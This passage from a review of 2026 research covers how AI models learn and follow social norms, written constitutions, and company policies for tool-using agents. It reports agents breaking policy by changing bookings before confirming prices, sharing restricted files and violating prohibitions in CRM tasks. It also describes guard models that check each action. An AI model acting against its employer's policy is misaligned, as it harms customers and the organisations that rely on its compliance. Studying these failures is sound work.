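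GPT-4o then turned each story into a four-panel comic strip. Five models that accept both text and images, including GPT-4o, answered eight questions about every story and every strip. They had to name the norm and the person it applied to, and the other six questions were yes-or-no, such as whether anyone had broken the norm.

| Model | Correct on text | Correct on comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.5% |
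| Qwen-2.5VL | 97.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| Average of all five | 95.3% | 83.6% |

The models did worst on the stories about punishing people who fail to punish, with a median accuracy of 75 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for ordinary violations.

The scores are less impressive than they look, because most of the correct answers are "no". For each norm, a program that always answered "no" would get 25 of the 36 yes-or-no questions about the six stories right, or 69 per cent. Two of the authors supplied the correct answers, although outside readers checked those for two of the five norms and agreed almost completely. The norms are also among the best known, and each story is about only one, whereas a robot in a real home has to notice which of many norms matters at that moment.

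### Which mug does the speaker mean?

People often rely on norms without mentioning them. Somebody in a shared kitchen might ask for a mug when one is clean and two have leftover coffee in them. If they want a drink, they mean the clean one, but if they are washing up, they probably mean a dirty one. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on requests like this. It uses 9,000 generated scenes, 1,000 for each of seven norms and two conflicts between norms, such as whether to deal with a hazard or a dirty item first.

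Each model received the scenes in three forms: a description alone, the description with a version in formal logic, and both with a list of the norms.

| Model | Description | With formal version | With formal version and norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6% | 51.4% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.8% | 45.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3 3B | 33.7% | 12.0% | 26.6% |
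| Average of all 12 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 70.5% |

The formal version made little difference on average, so unclear descriptions were probably not the main problem. Listing the norms helped almost every model. With the list, GPT-4.1 gave the expected answer nearly every time, which suggests it had mostly lacked the norm rather than the ability to apply it.

However, the expected answers are open to dispute. Abrams and colleagues began with 120 handwritten scenes and asked 210 people what the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object received the most votes or tied for the most, and generated all the other scenes from these. Even in those 51, people chose the expected object alone in only half of their responses, and chose it along with other objects in another third. For five of the nine categories, people agreed no more often than chance would predict.

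Eleven of the models also answered the 51 original scenes without help, and averaged 53 per cent. The figures for people and models aren't strictly comparable, because people could tick several objects, but they give little reason to think the models were worse than people at guessing an unstated norm. When a request divides people this much, a robot should probably ask what the speaker means, which the test didn't allow. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

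### Learning norms that nobody states

Newcomers to a group rarely get a list of its norms and have to work them out from how others behave. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. It uses 48 arbitrary norms that were unlikely to appear in the models' training text, such as including a lightning-bolt symbol, ending every message with "(end)" or replacing "and" with the invented word "drendal".

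The newcomer was a small model, Gemma-3 4B. It discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with two established agents, both running on GPT-5-nano, which already followed the norm. Each discussion went like this:

1. The newcomer proposes an answer and gives its reasons.
2. If its message follows the norm, the established agents share their own reasoning, which tends to improve its accuracy.
3. If its message breaks the norm, they reply only "No response."
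4. The newcomer revises its answer, and the exchange continues for three rounds.

There were 50 questions. The newcomer began by watching the others and took part more and more often as the discussions went on.

As a baseline, Wynn and colleagues gave the newcomer a record of its last ten discussions. Its accuracy stayed below 30 per cent and it rarely followed the norm. Using Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model, didn't solve the problem. They then added a module in which another model edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They tried four designs:

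- **Direct edit** rewrites the message to match transcripts of the established agents.
- **Infer and edit** writes down a guess at the norm and then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares the established agents' messages with the ones they rejected.
- **Theory of mind** keeps track of what each agent seems to believe and expect.

The newcomer followed the norm most often with direct editing, 61 per cent of the time on average. The choice of model mattered as much as the design. Across the four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 per cent, and Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano about 35 per cent each. Norms that required inserting a symbol or phrase were the easiest, at 61 per cent, while norms that required using a word an exact number of times reached only 17 per cent. With direct editing, Qwen3 8B followed a norm to open its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time, but followed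 the same kind of norm for "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time, so it can't have learned a general idea of a required opening.

Differences in the prompts probably explain some of the gap between the baseline and the modules. The baseline prompt included an instruction to re-establish dialogue if the others wouldn't engage, but no hint of a hidden rule. The modules' prompts included instructions to match the others' patterns or to look for a criterion. The low scores on exact counts are also hard to interpret, because a model could work out that it must use "true" exactly twice and then miscount.

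Wynn and colleagues next gave individual established agents habits that nobody enforced. The newcomers copied these too, and the better they followed the norm, the more habits they copied. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the module's description of the norm also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". Newcomers with the contrastive and theory-of-mind modules, which use evidence about rejected messages, copied somewhat less.

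Copying a star takes up almost no space, so the researchers also tried habits that took up more, such as opening with a sonnet, and limited the newcomer's messages to 200 words. The newcomer could have fit in both its answer and the norm by dropping the sonnet, but accuracy and compliance both fell steeply with nearly every module and model, and by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. Children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but psychologists have found that they do so less when copying has a downside.

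### Copied habits and the contrast with practices

In Bicchieri's terms, a newcomer that watches the others write stars can form an empirical expectation that they will keep doing so, but it has no grounds yet for a normative expectation that they want everyone to do it. The evidence to tell the two apart was available in principle, because stars can't be compulsory if only one of the established agents writes them and the other still shares its reasoning with it. The modules mostly failed to use this evidence and treated whatever they saw as a requirement. An agent with this fault would probably treat a social practice as a set of norms. At a family breakfast where the father hums, it might conclude that everyone has to hum.

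The experiment doesn't show that language models can't take part in practices, because the habits it tested belonged to single agents and had no purpose or social meaning. Participants in a practice share its activities and know what they lead to. Copying what people usually do is often a sensible way to join in, at least until it becomes inconvenient. A closer test would give all the established agents a common routine that none of them enforces, then make the routine inconvenient to see whether the newcomer changes its plans, as a commuter does in heavy snow, or keeps following the routine. Wynn and colleagues also studied only a single newcomer in a stable group, while real groups often have several newcomers and norms that are still changing.

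### Principles that developers write for their models

Companies that develop language models also write norms for them, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and the developer trains it on the results. In 2023, Anthropic researchers faced the old choice between standards and rules. They compared a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", with a list of specific ones. The largest models generalised from the single principle well enough to avoid, for example, expressing a wish for power, but specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms. Those models are now several generations old.

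A short general principle leaves most of the interpretation to the model, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is a serious weakness of constitutional AI. If a developer tells a model to be "just", how the model interprets the word will depend on culture and language, and nobody knows what it will do in a new kind of case.

Longer lists don't remove the problem. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a test in which five models judged whether responses complied with each of 56 rules from a constitution for AI. Most of the models tended to read the rules broadly, but this varied from rule to rule, and for many rules the models disagreed in a significant number of cases. The study counted a case as disputed if even one model dissented. By this strict standard, about 23 per cent of cases would be disputed if each model independently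 misjudged one in 20. Still, a developer that uses one model to judge another's compliance could get a different result under the same rules by switching judges.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* suggests adding a set of cases that people from varied backgrounds have already decided, much as courts build up precedents. Auditors could then ask the model about these cases and count its mistakes. The cases would also show where people disagree, as in the even split over whether a guide dog breaks a ban on dogs. But the model would still have to judge which decided case a new one most resembles, and two precedents may support opposite decisions.

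### Company policies and agents with tools

An agent that can use tools may cancel a booking or issue a refund, and its employer's policy may run to several pages of conditions that it has to check first. *PROBE* (2026) separates compliance with such a policy from finishing the task and from avoiding harmful language. Suppose an airline's agent must confirm the price with a customer before changing a flight. If it changes the flight and then mentions the price, it has broken the policy. The booking is still right and the messages are polite, so the violation can be found only by checking the order of events.

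Tests therefore need to reward agents both for acting and for holding back. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes τ²-bench, a widely used test in which an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop or a telephone company under a written policy. Some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and others require it to make the correct change, so an agent that always refuses or always agrees fails some of them.

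*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software that manages customer records. Of its 555 tasks, 165 prohibit certain actions or changes. Over 16 test runs, agents attempted these 165 tasks 2,640 times and respected every prohibition in 91.2 per cent of attempts. This rate is less reassuring because most failures came from leaving required work undone, and an agent that does nothing can't break a prohibition. The other 232 attempts (8.8 per cent) included at least one violation, which is a high rate for an agent that handles thousands of customers a day.

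Some violations happen because the agent can't see a fact that the policy depends on, however well it reads the policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tests five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in an office where the tools return business data without policy labels. In one condition, the prompt contains the organisation's general rules, but the agent can't see that a particular file is restricted to the personnel department, so it may share the file despite having a rule against sharing such files. A tool that returned the label with the file might solve this, but a better model wouldn't.

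Having another model check each action can help prevent ordinary violations. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a system that reads the whole conversation, compares a proposed action with the policy and a checklist, and either allows the action or explains what is missing. It caught a high share of violations while blocking about half as often as guards that see only the action, which can't check, for example, whether the customer has agreed to the price. But a model still makes the decision, so it may interpret the same policy differently at different times.

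### Drafting rules that somebody can enforce

A developer can limit the model's freedom by having it draft a precise rule in advance instead of interpreting the policy each time. The draft may read well but be useless, for example if it relies on evidence that the organization doesn't have. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (Kong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant that wants an attendance policy. A model may write that staff testimony will prove lateness, although the restaurant stores only check-in records.

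Their method settles five parts of the rule before writing any prose: whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires, what counts as evidence and how somebody checks it. Candidates for each part come from templates, a description of the workplace, its records and a language model's suggestions. A search program then tries 200 changes to the combination, favouring those that the records support. Kong and colleagues tested this on 88 goals. GPT-5.1 graded the finished text, and a program checked whether the rule was feasible:

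| Method | Text quality | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the rule directly | 68.8% | 0.0% |
| Model revises its own draft | 58.6% | 3.8% |
| Full method | 81.0% | 51.1% |
| Full method without the model's suggestions | 67.2% | 77.3% |
| Standard solver instead of the search | 64.8% | 60.6% |

The score of zero for direct writing may be too harsh, because the program checks for the five-part structure, which a model writing freely doesn't produce. On 53 tasks based on real policies, where the instructions spelled out most of the parts, directly written rules passed 62 per cent of the time and the full method's rules always passed.

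With the model's suggestions, the rules read better but were feasible less often. Kong and colleagues rank the full method first on a combined score in which quality counts for 80 per cent and feasibility for 20. On their figures, the version without the suggestions would come first if feasibility counted for more than about 35 per cent, which seems a reasonable weight for a rule that an employer will use to discipline people. Three human judges who examined 48 tasks also found the rules produced without suggestions executable slightly more often, 81 per cent of the time against 75 per cent, though they preferred the full method's rules overall. An incorrect description of the workplace lowered text quality by 9.7 points, so someone has to check the search's inputs as well as its output.

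### Models that draft and solvers that check

Several recent systems have a language model draft formal rules and an ordinary program enforce them. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model proposes rules based on descriptions of the agent's tools. It also uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks to find missing ones. Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, checks the proposals, and an administrator reviews them before they take effect. While the agent is working, a model may translate parts of the conversation into fixed values, but it doesn't decide whether to allow an action.

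This division keeps some of the flexibility. For example, a model might record whether the customer has agreed to the price, and a fixed rule would then allow or refuse the change. The model can still misread the customer, but an auditor can look up its one judgement, and the rule will always give the same result for the same judgement.

Automatic drafting can also cover more of a policy than programmers have covered by hand. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) reports this for a test with medical agents, in which a model repeatedly drafted and criticised formal rules. Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, compile an in-car assistant's policy into rules that a program can check. If the assistant's draft omits a required step, the program works out the exact command needed to add it, so the model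 doesn't have to interpret a reminder.

*interwhen* (2026) describes soft norms such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as especially hard to check. For firmer rules, it has a model write a formal specification, a checking program and a proof that the two agree, but a person still has to compare the specification with the original policy. It therefore makes sense to write fixed rules for actions that are hard to undo, such as refunds, and leave politeness to the model.

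That human comparison matters because models make mistakes when they translate norms into rules. *NOMOS* (2026) concludes that rules a language model extracts from a policy are "not safe to enforce mechanically". Most of the defects it found fall into a few recurring types, which a simple program can detect from the rule and the tool descriptions. One defect showed up only in records of what agents had done.

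No solver can certify that a formal policy is a faithful translation of a text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes that the two should allow the same actions in every situation, but nobody can test this directly, because the text is ambiguous. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, 2025), a proposal that has not yet been evaluated, gives an example that shows the difficulty. A team leader tells a coding agent, "I'll review the pull request in the next 24 hours." The agent records a formal commitment that once someone submits a pull request (a proposed change to the code), the leader will review it within 24 hours. The leader's 24 hours began when she spoke, but the agent's could begin with the submission. If the programmer submits the change ten hours after she speaks, the two deadlines are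 ten hours apart, and a consistency check would not reveal the mismatch because each version is consistent. The agent could avoid the misunderstanding by repeating the deadline to her as a date and time before it records the commitment.
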